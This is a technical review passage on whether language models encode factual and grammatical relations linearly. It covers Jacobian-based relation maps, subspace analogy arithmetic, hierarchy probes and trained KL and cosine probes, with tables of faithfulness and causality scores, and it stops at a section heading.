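In GPT-J, grammatical relations lead by 34 percentage points with the affine map and by 50 without the constant b. Xia and Kalita found a similar pattern in Llama-7B for English. They also found that maps that only add a constant vector to the subject's hidden state failed on morphology but did fairly well on many factual and lexical relations. For colours in other languages, adding b alone scored 45 per cent.

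This suggests that the maps succeed in two different ways. For plurals, W has to turn "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women", which it did even though both are irregular. For colours, much of the success may come from a constant that makes colour words more likely in general. The paper doesn't report a majority baseline, which would help because many things are green or white.

The grammar scores also call for some caution. The averages cover only 14 of the 20 grammatical relations in BATS, and the paper mentions prefixes as an exception to the pattern. Words with a prefix often begin with the same token. The correct answers for un- have only seven different first tokens and those for over- only four, so always guessing the most common one could score well. That strategy would not work for plurals, which have 47 different first tokens.

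Another concern is that the map can match the model's first token by repeating the subject, as when a tokenizer splits "righteousness" into "righteous" and "ness". Xia and Kalita counted how often W alone gave the full word and how often it gave only the stem. For plurals, it gave the full word in all 42 cases. For words in -ation, it gave 23 full words and 11 stems, but for words in -ness, it gave 7 full words and 35 stems. They take these counts as evidence that the map prefers full forms, but it does so for only two of the three relations. A useful control would be a map estimated from prompts in which the model repeats the subject.

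They also chose the best layer for each relation by its test score, which raises all the results somewhat. But this is unlikely to explain the 34-point gap between the groups. The plurals are the most convincing case because they have many different answers, include new words and show no sign of copied stems.

### Capitals and participles in a subspace

The order of the groups can change when one looks at only part of the hidden state. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested constant offsets in Llama-2-7B, such as Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing. Earlier work had found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, copy the meaning of an earlier word, while others copy its literal tokens. For each kind, Feucht and colleagues took the 80 strongest heads and summed the matrices that determine what a head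 reads from a hidden state and writes back. Multiplying a hidden state by one of these sums brings out the word's meaning or its written form, depending on the kind of head.

With the untransformed hidden states, the arithmetic found the right capital 47 per cent of the time. With the matrix for meaning, accuracy rose to 80 per cent, about as high as when the model answered directly after five examples. Only the words in the task were candidates, which made the test easier than searching a whole vocabulary. Keeping the input words among the candidates made it harder than the usual analogy test.

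The matrix for written form worked better for most grammatical tasks, such as turning "quick" into "quickly". Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but third-person verb forms worked only with the written-form matrix. Feucht and colleagues were surprised that present participles, such as "coding" from "code", did worse than capitals. Wrong answers were often one of the input words.

A relation can look less linear than it is because the hidden state also contains unrelated information. For example, "Athens" differs from "Greece" in spelling as well as meaning, and the spelling difference varies between capital-country pairs. The improvement from the matrices can't come from overfitting to the capitals, because the matrices come from attention heads selected for how they copy text. Keeping only 256 of each matrix's 4,096 dimensions did not lower the accuracy.

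### Hierarchies with one parent per concept

The lexicographic relations in BATS include broader terms, which show the same pattern as France and Canada. "Feline" and "mammal" are both correct for "cat", but only "mammal" is also correct for "dog", so no embedding can make the whole relation exactly linear. Treating each level separately removes this obstacle, because every animal has a single parent at a given level.

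In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of this kind, such as one in which Tokyo belongs to Japan, Japan to Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia to Asia. They used four language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and kept only the facts that a model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test. Their method has three steps.

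1. From eight child–parent pairs, estimate an affine map that takes the child's hidden state to the parent's hidden state in a later layer. Each domain and level has its own map.
2. Use an approximate inverse of the map to carry each parent's hidden state back to the child's layer, which gives one direction per parent.
3. Assign a new child to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's hidden state.

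They estimated the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they estimated on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. However, the second step does use correctly labelled pairs from the test branches, since the direction for Japan is an average over prompts about places in Japan.

The table shows the range across the four models. Accuracy is the share of children assigned to the true parent. To compute the causality score, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the true parent's direction from the child's hidden state, added another parent's direction, and counted how often the model then ranked the new parent above the true one.

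| Domain | Accuracy | Causality score |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.70–0.77 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Research topics | 0.53–0.69 | 0.12–0.19 |
| People and occupations | 0.85–0.92 | 0.25–0.69 |
| Organisations | 0.90–0.98 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Organisms | 0.75–0.90 | 0.12–0.65 |

Factual and lexical relations can therefore be largely linear in this sense when each subject has one object. No subject (child) in the study has several objects (parents) at one level, as Canada would with its two languages. The study also includes no grammatical relations, so it can't show whether they are more linear than factual and lexical ones.

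On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's average accuracy was 0.75. Averaging the hidden states of each parent's children gave 0.40, and a linear classifier gave 0.55 even though it had seen some of the test data. A small nonlinear network reached only 0.34, but some levels have only a few dozen pairs to train it on, so this result doesn't rule out a nonlinear part of the relation. A single linear map for all domains and levels reached 0.66, so part of what the maps capture seems common to many kinds of hierarchy.

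Sakata and colleagues also shuffled the parents, and accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018. They shuffled only the test labels and did not re-estimate the maps. Every child received a wrong parent, so each correct assignment became an error and the score had to be low. The shuffle does confirm that the maps do more than tell countries from cities, but it is a weaker baseline than repeating the whole procedure with shuffled pairs.

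The causality scores have a stronger control. On Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length succeeded in only 0.14 per cent of cases, while the estimated directions succeeded in 56 per cent. But an edit counted as a success if the model preferred the new parent to the old one, which is an easier test than choosing it over all the alternatives. In a related test, the new parent came first among all the answer choices in 31 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the model. High accuracy did not guarantee a high causality score. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, accuracy was 0.80, but the edits succeeded only 12 per cent of the time.

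## Can one linear map stand in for a language model's recall of a fact?

The maps used by Xia and Kalita, and by Sakata and colleagues, come from a method that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2023. When GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", the vector for Miles Davis goes through many layers of nonlinear computation. Hernandez and colleagues replaced that computation with one matrix multiplication and one addition, then checked how often the answer stayed the same. In almost half of the relations, it stayed the same for most subjects. In a few others it almost never did, even though GPT-J itself answered correctly.

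### From "Miles Davis" to "trumpet"

Let s be the hidden state at "Davis", the last token of the subject, after some layer ℓ. By then the earlier layers have added information about the person, such as his instrument and his birthplace. Let o be the hidden state after the last layer at the end of the prompt, from which the unembedding produces "trumpet". Everything the model computes between the two is a function F:

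o = F(s)

F also depends on the rest of the prompt, which stays fixed. If the prompt continued with "was born in" instead of "plays the", F would be a different function.

F is not linear, but a smooth function is nearly linear close to any one point. For a musician with hidden state s₁, the first-order Taylor expansion is

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁)

J₁ is the Jacobian of F at s₁. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which entry j of the output changes as entry k of the input changes. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so the Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries, which standard software can calculate from the model's weights. Multiplying out the brackets in F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁) gives an affine map with the matrix J₁ and the constant F(s₁) − J₁s₁.

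An expansion around one musician may be poor for others, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight examples of the relation:

W = (1/8) Σ J_i

b = (1/8) Σ [F(s_i) − J_i s_i]

For each example, they put the other seven before the prompt as completed sentences, such as "Carol Jantsch plays the tuba", which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument. The matrix W is computed from the model's derivatives, not fitted to the eight objects, so it can't overfit the pairs the way a regression can.

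The averages are justified if F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s), where the error ε and its derivative average to zero over the subjects. The average Jacobian then equals W. In practice, the average Jacobian is too small, so the assumption does not fully hold.

### Why the matrix needs a scaling factor

The map that Hernandez and colleagues use has one more number, β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J. To measure how far W alone underestimates changes in F, they compared the change it predicts between two subjects with the actual change. The actual change was about 2.5 times as large as predicted for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times as large for countries and their capitals. They attribute the gap to layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states to a standard size inside the model. This rescaling can leave a derivative with the right direction but the wrong length.

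A curve that flattens near the examples has the same effect. Suppose F has one input and one output, F(s) = tanh(s), and the two examples are at s = −1.2 and s = 1.2. The slope at both is 0.305, so W gives a rise in output of 0.305 × 2.4 = 0.73 between them. The actual rise is from −0.83 to 0.83, or 1.67. Multiplying W by 2.28 gives the right change.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) describes a problem that arises without β. With β = 1, the map is the average of F(s_i) + J_i(s − s_i) over the examples. The first term is the same for every subject, and only the second depends on the musician. If the second term is too short, the first dominates and the map gives nearly every musician the same instrument. The paper's version multiplies only the difference s − s_i by β, whereas in the original formula a larger β also shifts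 all predictions by a common amount.

For GPT-J, the map with β = 0 returns the constant b whatever the subject, and it agreed with the model for 17 per cent of subjects on average over the relations. Agreement rose to 43 per cent with β = 1 and 59 per cent with β = 2.25, then fell slowly to 52 per cent at β = 5. The map with β = 0 works like the constant guesses among the baselines above, so the comparison shows that most of the map's success depends on the subject, though a better constant than b might score more than 17 per cent.

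### How to turn a trumpet into a guitar

Hernandez and colleagues score the map in two ways. The first is faithfulness, which Xia and Kalita also used. If top(x) is the token that the unembedding scores highest for the hidden state x, faithfulness is the share of held-out subjects with

top(LRE(s)) = top(F(s))

The second score tests the map in reverse. If LRE describes how the model gets from subject to object, its inverse should show how to change the subject's hidden state to get a different object. Subtracting βWs + b = o from βWs′ + b = o′ gives

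s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

To change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on "Miles Davis plays the" and record the final hidden state o, which yields "trumpet".
2. Run it on "Cat Stevens plays the" and record o′, which yields "guitar".
3. Compute the edit Δs = W†(o′ − o), where W† is an approximate inverse of W.
4. Run the first prompt again, and add Δs to the hidden state at "Davis" after layer ℓ.
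5. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the top token.

Before the edit, GPT-J continued the sentence with "trumpet in his band". After it, the continuation was "guitar live with his band". The causality score is the share of such edits that make the new object the model's top answer:

top(F(s + Δs)) = top(o′)

The edit in step 3 differs from the formula above it in two ways. First, it omits the factor 1/β, which makes the edit 2.25 times as long as the map implies. Hernandez and colleagues left the factor out because they found that shorter edits worked less well. Second, it replaces the exact inverse of W with a low-rank one. Suppose W stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired change is (1, 0.05), where the 0.05 is noise. The exact inverse divides by these factors and gives (0.5, 5), which is nearly all noise. A rank-1 inverse keeps only the direction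 with the larger factor and gives (0.5, 0). The best ranks for GPT-J were between 17 and 243, out of a possible 4,096.

An edit could also succeed by writing "guitar" into the subject's position for later layers to copy. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues replaced s with o′ and, separately, with the unembedding vector of "guitar". They also replaced s with Cat Stevens's hidden state s′, which should give the best result an edit at that position could achieve. Across layers, the success rate of the map's edits closely followed that of inserting s′ and differed from those of the other two replacements.

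### The 47 relations

The data set has 47 relations in four groups. Hernandez and colleagues took six of the factual relations from the database Wikidata and the rest from an earlier collection of facts, and they compiled the other three groups themselves.

| Group | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J gets right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | company and headquarters |
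| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit and colour |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | adjective and superlative |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation and stereotypical gender |

The tests covered GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, and included only the pairs that a model already gets right. A low score therefore can't result from missing knowledge, and faithfulness is the same as accuracy because the model's answer is always the true one.

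They chose β once for each model, and the layer and rank separately for each relation, to maximize the causality score. The results are averages over 24 random choices of the eight examples. But some relations leave few subjects for testing. The list of capitals has 24 countries, so only 16 remain after setting aside eight as examples, and each of those counts for about six percentage points.

The score covers only the first token of the object, because the final hidden state predicts only one token. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) gives the example of "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights", which such a test can't distinguish. This makes no difference for 26 of the relations, because no two of their objects share a first token. Relations whose objects are parents or universities are affected most.

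### Where the map succeeds and where it fails

The map's prediction matched GPT-J's for more than 60 per cent of subjects in 22 of the 46 relations with published scores. The table shows a selection.

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness (%) | Causality score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and comparative | 57 | 98 | 94 |
| Verb and past tense | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Country and capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
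| Athlete and sport | 5 | 76 | 94 |
| Occupation and typical age | 2 | 68 | 100 |
| Person and university | 69 | 64 | 91 |
| Musician and instrument | 6 | 59 | 76 |
| Star and constellation | 31 | 41 | 27 |
| Landmark and country | 91 | 36 | 68 |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 21 | 49 |
| Pokémon and its evolution | 44 | 15 | 25 |
| Person and father | 968 | 7 | 28 |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 6 | 31 |

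Grammatical relations again score highest. The relation in the running example, musician and instrument, scores just under 60 per cent, although it has only six possible answers.

Some of the 22 successes are less impressive than others. Twelve of these relations have ten or fewer different objects, and four have only two, so guessing could give the right object for many subjects. The map generally beats random guessing, but Hernandez and colleagues don't report a majority baseline. For the relation between occupation and typical age, the map's 68 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent from random guessing.

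A shared first token can inflate a score, as it may for universities. Of the 69 universities in the data, 29 have names that begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found that a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, answers with that word for 54 of the 91 people, so a map that always returned "University" would agree with it 59 per cent of the time. The 64 per cent in GPT-J may therefore be weak evidence that the map captures who studied where. Capitals, comparatives and past tenses are much better evidence, because each has dozens of different answers or nearly as many answers as subjects, so a constant answer would almost always be wrong.

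The clearest failure is the relation between companies and their CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues report in their main text that GPT-J gave the right CEO for 69 companies (a table in the appendix gives an average of about 90), but the map gave the same answer as GPT-J for only 6 per cent of them. No other layer or choice of examples helped, and none of the other linear methods they tried did better. The model can therefore recall a fact reliably even when none of these maps can reproduce the recall.

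Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model uses a nonlinear procedure for such relations. They observe that results are worst when the objects are names of people or companies, and suggest that there are too many possible names for a single layer to encode linearly. The number of objects can't be the whole explanation, though, because the map does very well on 79 superlatives (93 per cent) and badly on 44 Pokémon. First tokens can't explain the failures either. The 968 fathers have only 400 different first tokens, which should make agreement easier.

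Causality scores are higher than faithfulness scores for every relation in GPT-J except comparatives and constellations. Even for CEOs, 31 per cent of the edits succeed. One reason may be that editing is easier. The edit starts from o′, a hidden state that already yields the new name, and only has to push the model towards that name, whereas a faithful map has to produce the name from the company alone.

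Across relations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J, so relations with a faithful map also tended to allow successful edits. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B gave similar correlations (0.85 and 0.83). The GPT-J figure depends partly on the settings. Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two scores agree as well as possible, and with β = 1 the correlation would have been 0.58. They also chose the layer and rank that gave the best causality score. When they chose them for the best faithfulness instead, the correlation was still fairly strong, at 0.74.

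The wording of the prompt made little difference. With four ways of asking for a country's capital, faithfulness stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. The relations that a linear map approximated well in GPT-J also tended to be approximated well in GPT-2 XL (rank correlation 0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.71).

These three models date from 2019 to 2023, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But Rohweder and colleagues reproduced the same spread in OLMo-3-7B in 2026, from 87.5 per cent for capitals to 7.5 per cent for fathers. They also cite evidence that how often facts appear in the training data explains part of the spread.

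### The drop in late layers

The result also depends on which layer the subject's hidden state comes from. For athletes and their sports, the map worked well on states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, but faithfulness fell steeply for later layers.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the hidden state has two functions that compete in late layers. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the hidden state at "Messi" holds information about Messi, but the model also has to use it to predict the next token, "plays". The information needed for that prediction may eventually displace the rest. They tested this by removing the words between subject and object, so that the prompt was a list of athletes, each followed by a sport. The next token after "Messi" is then the sport, and the two functions no longer conflict. With these prompts, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

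The drop probably occurs because the subject's position no longer contains the sport in late layers. Attention may already have moved that information to the end of the prompt. The drop therefore doesn't show that late layers process the relation less linearly.

Causality scores fall at even earlier layers than faithfulness scores, for a different reason. An edit after layer 15 leaves the hidden states of "Davis" in the first 15 layers unchanged, and attention has already carried information about the original subject from those states to later tokens. Replacing s with the other subject's true hidden state s′ also stops working in these layers, which shows that the problem is this kind of edit, not the map. Chanin and colleagues avoid it by editing every layer. The problem probably also explains why the layers that Hernandez and colleagues selected for the best causality score are no later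 than layer 11.

### Facts that the model does not state

A map for one relation can be applied to any hidden state, whatever the model is about to output. Hernandez and colleagues call this use an attribute lens. They tested it on prompts designed to make GPT-J output a wrong answer. One kind of prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then gave the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The other kind stated the falsehood once and included an instruction to repeat it exactly.

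GPT-J was given 11,891 prompts of each kind. Its top answer was the true one for 2 per cent of the first kind and 3 per cent of the second. The map, applied to the hidden state at the subject's last mention, ranked the true object first in 54 and 63 per cent of cases. So the map often still recovers "London" from the hidden state at "England" when the model outputs "Oslo".

These cases would count as failures under the faithfulness measure, because the map and the model disagree. They show that the map can recover a fact from the subject's hidden state but doesn't account for how the rest of the prompt may change the answer.

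### Comparison with simpler linear maps

Hernandez and colleagues compared their map with four alternatives, each of which omits something.

| Method | Prediction for o | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | s | any transformation of the hidden state |
| Translation | s + average of (o_i − s_i) | the matrix W |
| Input embeddings | an affine map from the subject's input embedding | the early layers |
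| Regression | an affine map fitted to eight pairs | the model's derivatives |

The Jacobian map was the most faithful of the five for all four groups of relations. The identity method did badly, so the subject's hidden state does not already look like the answer. Translation, the constant offset from the first word-vector experiments, also scored lower, which shows that the matrix matters. The map from input embeddings did worse too, so the information that the early layers add about a subject is important. Gender was an exception, because the best layer for guessing the gender of a first name was the input embedding itself.

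The comparison with regression needs more care because eight pairs give only 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 equations for the matrix's 16.8 million entries. Infinitely many maps therefore fit the pairs exactly, as with the BATS pairs. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* about their own regressions, which used more than eight pairs but still had fewer pairs than dimensions.

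The usual choice is the map whose matrix has the smallest norm. After subtracting the average, eight subjects span at most seven directions, and this map discards any part of a new subject's hidden state outside them. If the new subject differed from the average in a random direction, those seven would capture only 7/4,096, or 0.17 per cent, of the squared difference. Real hidden states vary along shared directions, so the true figure is higher, but the map will still lose much of what distinguishes one subject from another.

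A regression predicts a weighted mixture of its training objects, so it also has to approximate Paris by combining eight other capitals. This is less of a problem for musicians, because the eight examples may well include a trumpeter.

The Jacobian map uses the same eight examples as regression but gets far more information from each. Regression gets one input vector and one output vector per example, each with 4,096 numbers. The Jacobian also shows how the output responds to a small change in each of the 4,096 input directions. Those responses depend on weights the model learned from all its training text, including text about countries that are not among the examples.

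The experiment therefore shows that a linear map estimated from derivatives is better than one fitted to eight pairs. Regression might still work with more data. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hundreds of subjects, and the probes clearly beat a majority baseline.

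## Does the verdict depend on how the linear map is estimated?

GPT-J gives the correct CEO for dozens of companies, but the Jacobian map reproduces almost none of those answers. Either no linear map leads from a company's vector to its CEO, or one exists and derivatives at eight examples are not enough to find it. Two studies from 2026 instead train the map on hundreds or thousands of examples. One of them finds linear structure where the Jacobian map fails, so a verdict of "not linear" has sometimes meant only that the Jacobian method missed the linear structure. Neither study tests the relation between companies and their CEOs.

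### How a derivative can miss a linear pattern

Using more examples to estimate the Jacobian map would probably not improve it much. Hernandez and colleagues used eight because that was the most their graphics card's memory could hold, but for most relations the scores levelled off after about five. If the method misses a linear relation, the derivative itself is a more likely cause than too few examples.

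Suppose again that the model computes tanh(s) from a subject with a single coordinate s, and answers "yes" if the result is positive and "no" if negative. Every subject lies at s = 3 or s = −3, where the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0099. Three "yes" examples and two "no" examples give W = 0.0099 and b = 0.193. Even with β = 5, the map predicts 0.34 for s = 3 and 0.05 for s = −3, so it answers "yes" for every subject. A least-squares line through the same five examples has a slope of 0.33 and gets every subject right.

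The Jacobian map works only if the model's computation is nearly linear over the whole range of subjects, but a trained map works whenever the answers are close to a linear function of the hidden states, however the model computes them. For example, a straight line can predict the answer from s even if the model computes it with a step that lies between two groups of subjects, where there are no examples.

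The verdict can also change while the estimator stays the same. In OLMo-3-7B the Jacobian map scores 87.5 per cent on the usual list of capitals. Rohweder and colleagues also tested it on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model gave all 22 capitals correctly, but the map got only 12 right: 7 of the 9 countries from the usual list and 5 of the 13 others, which are rarer in text. Scoring can also inflate the result. At first the map matched the model on every president's year of birth and year of election, because the tokenizer splits off the space before a number and both had produced only that space. Moving the space into the prompt reduced agreement to 74 per cent for year of birth and 79 per cent for year of election.

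### A probe trained on the model's own answers

Valer and colleagues test a definition of relational linearity from Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*. In their experiments the subject is a whole sentence, such as "I will be going to the concert", and a query asks for its tense. Let p(y | s) be the probability that the model gives to the answer y when it has both the query and the sentence s, rescaled so that the permitted answers ("past", "present" and "future") add up to 1. The probe has to predict these probabilities from h(s), the hidden state at the end of the sentence when the model processes it without the query:

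q(y | s) = exp(w_y·h(s) + b_y) / Σ_y′ exp(w_y′·h(s) + b_y′)

Each permitted answer has its own vector w_y and its own number b_y. Training adjusts them to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over N sentences:

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_y p(y | s) log [p(y | s) / q(y | s)]

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree exactly. Suppose the model gives past, present and future the probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. A probe that predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.03, and one that predicts 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has a divergence of 0.35. Both would have the same faithfulness score because both rank "past" first.

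Valer and colleagues queried Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B about four properties of sentences: language, tense, whether the sentence is subjective and whether it is true. They used between 8,090 and 10,000 sentences for each query and trained the probe on 80 per cent of them. For a baseline, they trained the same probe after randomly shuffling the hidden states among the sentences. The table gives F1 scores for middle layers, counting the model's own top answer as correct. F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of an answer that are correct with the share of sentences with that answer that the probe finds. A perfect score is 1.

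| Query | Possible answers | Model | Permuted baseline | Jacobian map | KL probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 3 | Llama | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Tense | 3 | Gemma | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Subjectivity | 2 | Llama | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Subjectivity | 2 | Gemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 2 | Llama | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Truth | 2 | Gemma | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

For language, with 20 possible answers, the KL probe scored 0.98 in Llama against a baseline of 0.05, and 0.62 in Gemma against 0.13. The Jacobian map did much worse than the probe in Llama and somewhat worse in Gemma, where it scored 0.48.

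Tense is the clearest case of a linear pattern that the Jacobian map missed. In Llama, the map did worse than the permuted baseline, while a linear probe on the same kind of hidden state was almost always right. For truth, however, the two methods agreed.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the Jacobian map had five examples and the probe had thousands. The map also needed a different prompt, so the two methods were predicting somewhat different answers from the model. Valer and colleagues searched for the best β only up to 5, and the best value was 5 in four of the eight cases, so a larger β might have done better. In Llama the map for subjectivity strongly favoured "False", and in Gemma the map for language favoured "Arabic" and "Swahili". The tanh example fails in the same way, but Valer and colleagues suspect that the change of prompt caused the problem in their maps.

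For truth, at least, rewording the query mattered less than changing the method. With the labels "Valid"/"Invalid" or "Yes"/"No" instead of "True"/"False", the probe's score stayed between 0.93 and 0.94 in Llama and between 0.90 and 0.92 in Gemma. But when the query about language was written in Italian or Spanish, the score in Gemma dropped from 0.62 to 0.51.

### When a small divergence means little

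If a model gives the same probabilities for every sentence, a probe can copy them with all its weights at zero. Valer and colleagues therefore compute a collapse score:

C = 1 − H(average of p) + average of H(p)

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly probability spreads over the answers, scaled from 0 to 1. C is 0 if the model answers confidently and gives each answer equally often, because the average of p is then even while each single p is concentrated on one answer. If p never changes, the two entropies cancel and C is 1. Gemma's score for subjectivity is 0.91, so even a perfect probe for that query would show little. The other seven scores lie between 0.05 and 0.57.

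This score also gives a baseline equivalent to a majority baseline, but for probabilities. Among all probes that ignore the sentence, the best always predicts the average of p, and its divergence is (1 − C) × log k for k possible answers. Valer and colleagues don't calculate this baseline, but it follows from the scores they report (with natural logarithms).

| Query | Model | Collapse score | Best constant guess | KL probe |
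|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Llama | 0.46 | 1.62 | 0.06 |
| Language | Gemma | 0.22 | 2.34 | 2.19 |
| Tense | Llama | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Tense | Gemma | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.23 |
| Subjectivity | Llama | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Truth | Llama | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The probe is far better than a constant guess on all four queries in Llama, but only on tense in Gemma. For language in Gemma, the probe's divergence is 2.19, only slightly better than the 2.34 a constant guess would reach. The permuted baseline has a divergence of 6.16 because it has fitted noise, so comparing the probe with it exaggerates the probe's success. The probe's F1 score shows that it often finds Gemma's top answer. But Gemma tends to give that answer a probability close to 1, and the divergence rises sharply when the probe is confidently wrong. The language of a sentence is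 therefore partly linear in Gemma when measured by the top answer, but hardly linear when measured by the probabilities.

These queries also have few possible answers, which limits what they show about relations in general. With two answers, only the difference between the two vectors w_y affects the probabilities, so the probe amounts to a single direction in the hidden state. For truth and subjectivity, the experiment therefore tests whether a concept is a direction. A map from countries to capitals, by contrast, has to produce dozens of different objects. The KL probe could not be tested on held-out pairs for this relation, because it learns a separate vector for each answer and would have no training examples for a new country's capital.

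### Predicting the answer's output vector

Ravfogel and colleagues avoid that limit by training a map whose output is a vector. For each relation, they fit an affine map from the subject's hidden state s to u, the unembedding of the first token of the correct object. The loss is

1 − cos(Ws + b, u)

They chose the cosine over squared error, which had shrunk the predictions towards zero. The matrix W is a product of two thinner matrices, which limits its rank to 512. For a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, these matrices have 4.2 million trainable parameters in total. They trained on 80 per cent of the subjects and tested on the rest.

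The subjects were people, companies, buildings, programming languages and films. Ravfogel and colleagues had the language model Claude compile the facts and told it to leave out any entity it was unsure about. They tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine between its unembedding and the prediction.

Their main score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average over subjects of 1 divided by the correct token's rank. If the correct token ranks first, second and tenth for three subjects, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. The score gives partial credit when the correct token ranks below first, so it can't be lower than the share of subjects for which that token ranks first. The table shows averages over the five models.

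| Category | Subjects | Relations | Mean reciprocal rank, input embeddings | Mean reciprocal rank, best layer | Correct token first, best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63 |
| Companies | 1,312 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52 |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47 |
| Programming languages | 328 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48 |
| Films | 442 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38 |

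The column for input embeddings is a better baseline than random guessing, which would pick the right token about once in 100,000 tries. Input embeddings carry only what the tokens of a name reveal, such as the likely gender of a first name, and a map trained on them can also learn which answers are common. The layers of the model add 0.25 to that score for people but only 0.10 for programming languages. Choosing the best layer by its score on the test subjects also raises the results a little.

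A second experiment used T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences matched with facts from Wikidata. For each model, Ravfogel and colleagues kept only facts for which the first token of the correct object was among the model's top three predictions. In three models, the map put the correct token first for 53 to 55 per cent of held-out subjects on average, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for the majority baseline. Accuracy varied widely by relation. For the languages a person speaks, it was about 85 per cent in all three models. For place of birth, which has many more possible answers, it was 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B and 35 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

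Ravfogel and colleagues consider their target more demanding than that of Hernandez and colleagues, whose map predicts the final hidden state, which the unembedding then converts into a word. The difference is small at test time because both methods compare a predicted vector with each token's unembedding, one by cosine and the other by the model's usual scoring. A map that passes one test should therefore often pass the other. The better results probably owe more to training on hundreds of subjects instead of eight than to the choice of target. But Ravfogel and colleagues didn't run the Jacobian method on the same relations, so their results can't separate the effect of the training size from that of the target.

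### What training can add to a map

A trained map may rely on regularities that the model itself does not use. Suppose every sitar player among the training subjects is Indian. The map can then predict "sitar" from the part of the hidden state that encodes nationality, even if the model does not use nationality to name instruments. The Jacobian gives no weight to a direction the model does not use, because a small change along it leaves the output unchanged. This is the strongest argument for the older method, and Hernandez and colleagues make a similar point, that they extract the map from the model without training anything new.

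The argument has two limits. First, a map built from derivatives is not necessarily specific to its relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) finds that such maps extract coarse properties that many relations share. Second, comparing a trained probe's output with the model's answers can at least show that the probe follows the model and not just the facts. Llama judged subjectivity badly, with an F1 score of 0.63 against the correct labels. The KL probe also scored 0.63 against those labels, but it scored 0.88 against Llama's answers. It had therefore learned to predict many of Llama's mistakes, which a probe that had solved the task independently would not do. However, it may have relied on cues that merely accompany those mistakes.

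The main experiment of Ravfogel and colleagues lacks this safeguard, because its maps are trained to predict the true answers, whether or not the model would give them. Restricting T-REx to facts the model knows largely removes this problem, but they acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. Hernandez and colleagues used the inverse of their Jacobian map to change GPT-J's answers, which provides causal evidence that trained maps still lack.

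A failed Jacobian map is much weaker evidence than a successful one, as the results for tense in Llama show, so the question remains open for CEOs and parents. The closest relations in the data of Ravfogel and colleagues are a company's founder and a film's director, but the published scores average these with easier relations, such as a company's country or a film's original language. A direct test would be to train a map on several hundred subjects for which a model gives the correct answer, then compare it with maps trained on shuffled pairs. GPT-J names too few CEOs correctly for this test. The data for parents already exist, because LLaMA-13B correctly names the fathers of about 675 people in the set that Hernandez and colleagues compiled.

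## Why do linear relations form, and why only for some facts?

For word vectors, one can derive constant offsets from how often words occur near each other, although nothing in the training requires them. For facts in language models, the main evidence is a correlation between how linear a relation is and how often its subjects and objects occur together in the training text. The two lines of research seem to conflict, because word analogies still mostly work when researchers delete every sentence containing both words of a pair from the training text.

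### From co-occurrence to constant offsets

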